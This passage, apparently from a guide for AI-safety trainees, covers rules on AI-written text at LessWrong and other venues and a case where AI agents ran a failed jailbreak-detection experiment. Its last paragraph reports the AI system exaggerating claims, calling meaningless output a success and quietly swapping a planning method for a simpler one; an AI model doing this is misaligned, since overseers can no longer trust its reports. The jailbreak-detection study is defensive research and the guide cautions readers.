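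LessWrong now requires authors to put text written by a language model in a labelled block, and automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI-detection system outside those blocks. Light editing is acceptable, which means suggested changes to a few scattered sentences. Letting a model rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs goes beyond light editing. First-time writers may not include any AI-written text, and a new user's post that consists mostly of labelled blocks is unlikely to be accepted. People who are not fluent in English can write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

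The moderators' reasoning applies particularly well to failed experiments. They want to be able to ask an author "Why are you so confident in this?" without hearing that a model wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. Readers of a null result depend on the author to say what they checked and what they only suspect. A model can easily turn "I think the training was too weak" into "the training was too weak", and a tired author may not notice. But the filter also excludes some useful information, such as the rejected activation-copying post's warning about a common kind of experiment.

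Other venues have different rules on AI writing. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses software to scan each post and label it with the amount of AI writing it contains (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). The Alignment Journal intends to let authors use language models freely but hold them responsible for the result. NeurIPS does not ask authors in its main track to document help from language models with editing or basic code. In its separate track for position papers, people must write most of the text, and NeurIPS decided to ask for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions, or 12.7%. A trainee should therefore check a venue's rules before drafting.

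For a first LessWrong post, the safest approach is to write the text yourself and use AI for other parts of the work, such as calculating the smallest detectable effect, tidying the code or looking for mistakes. The activation-copying author gave each headline result to a model in a fresh conversation, without any background, and told it to find why the result was wrong. About an hour before publishing, the author learned this way that an apparently successful positive control was meaningless.

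### A negative result by an AI system

AI systems can also run the experiments that fail. Lossfunk built a system of six AI agents to take research ideas from conception to publication, and used another AI tool, Claude Code, to run the experiments and write the papers. Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as the main author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

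The system tested whether it could spot jailbreaks by asking a model the same thing several times and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varied. The hypothesis was that a jailbreak would create a conflict inside the model and make its answers inconsistent. When this did not work, the system investigated why instead. It found that well-aligned models refuse jailbreaks with nearly identical stock phrases, which the measure counts as a sign that nothing is wrong, so better alignment made detection worse. The paper was a borderline acceptance that passed a code audit, and the human reviewer valued it for identifying "a clear and reproducible failure mode". A paper reporting only that the detector had failed would probably not have been accepted.

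Lossfunk estimates that the work was 95% autonomous. People chose the ideas, gave some guidance during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. The system exaggerated repeatedly, and sometimes described meaningless output as a successful test of its hypothesis. It also tended to simplify a method when the code would not run. In one project, a complex planning algorithm gradually turned into a basic standard one. If a trainee's coding agent does the same, the write-up may report the failure of a method that nobody tested. Before posting a null result from an agent's experiment, the trainee should read the code and confirm that it still implements the method named in the title.
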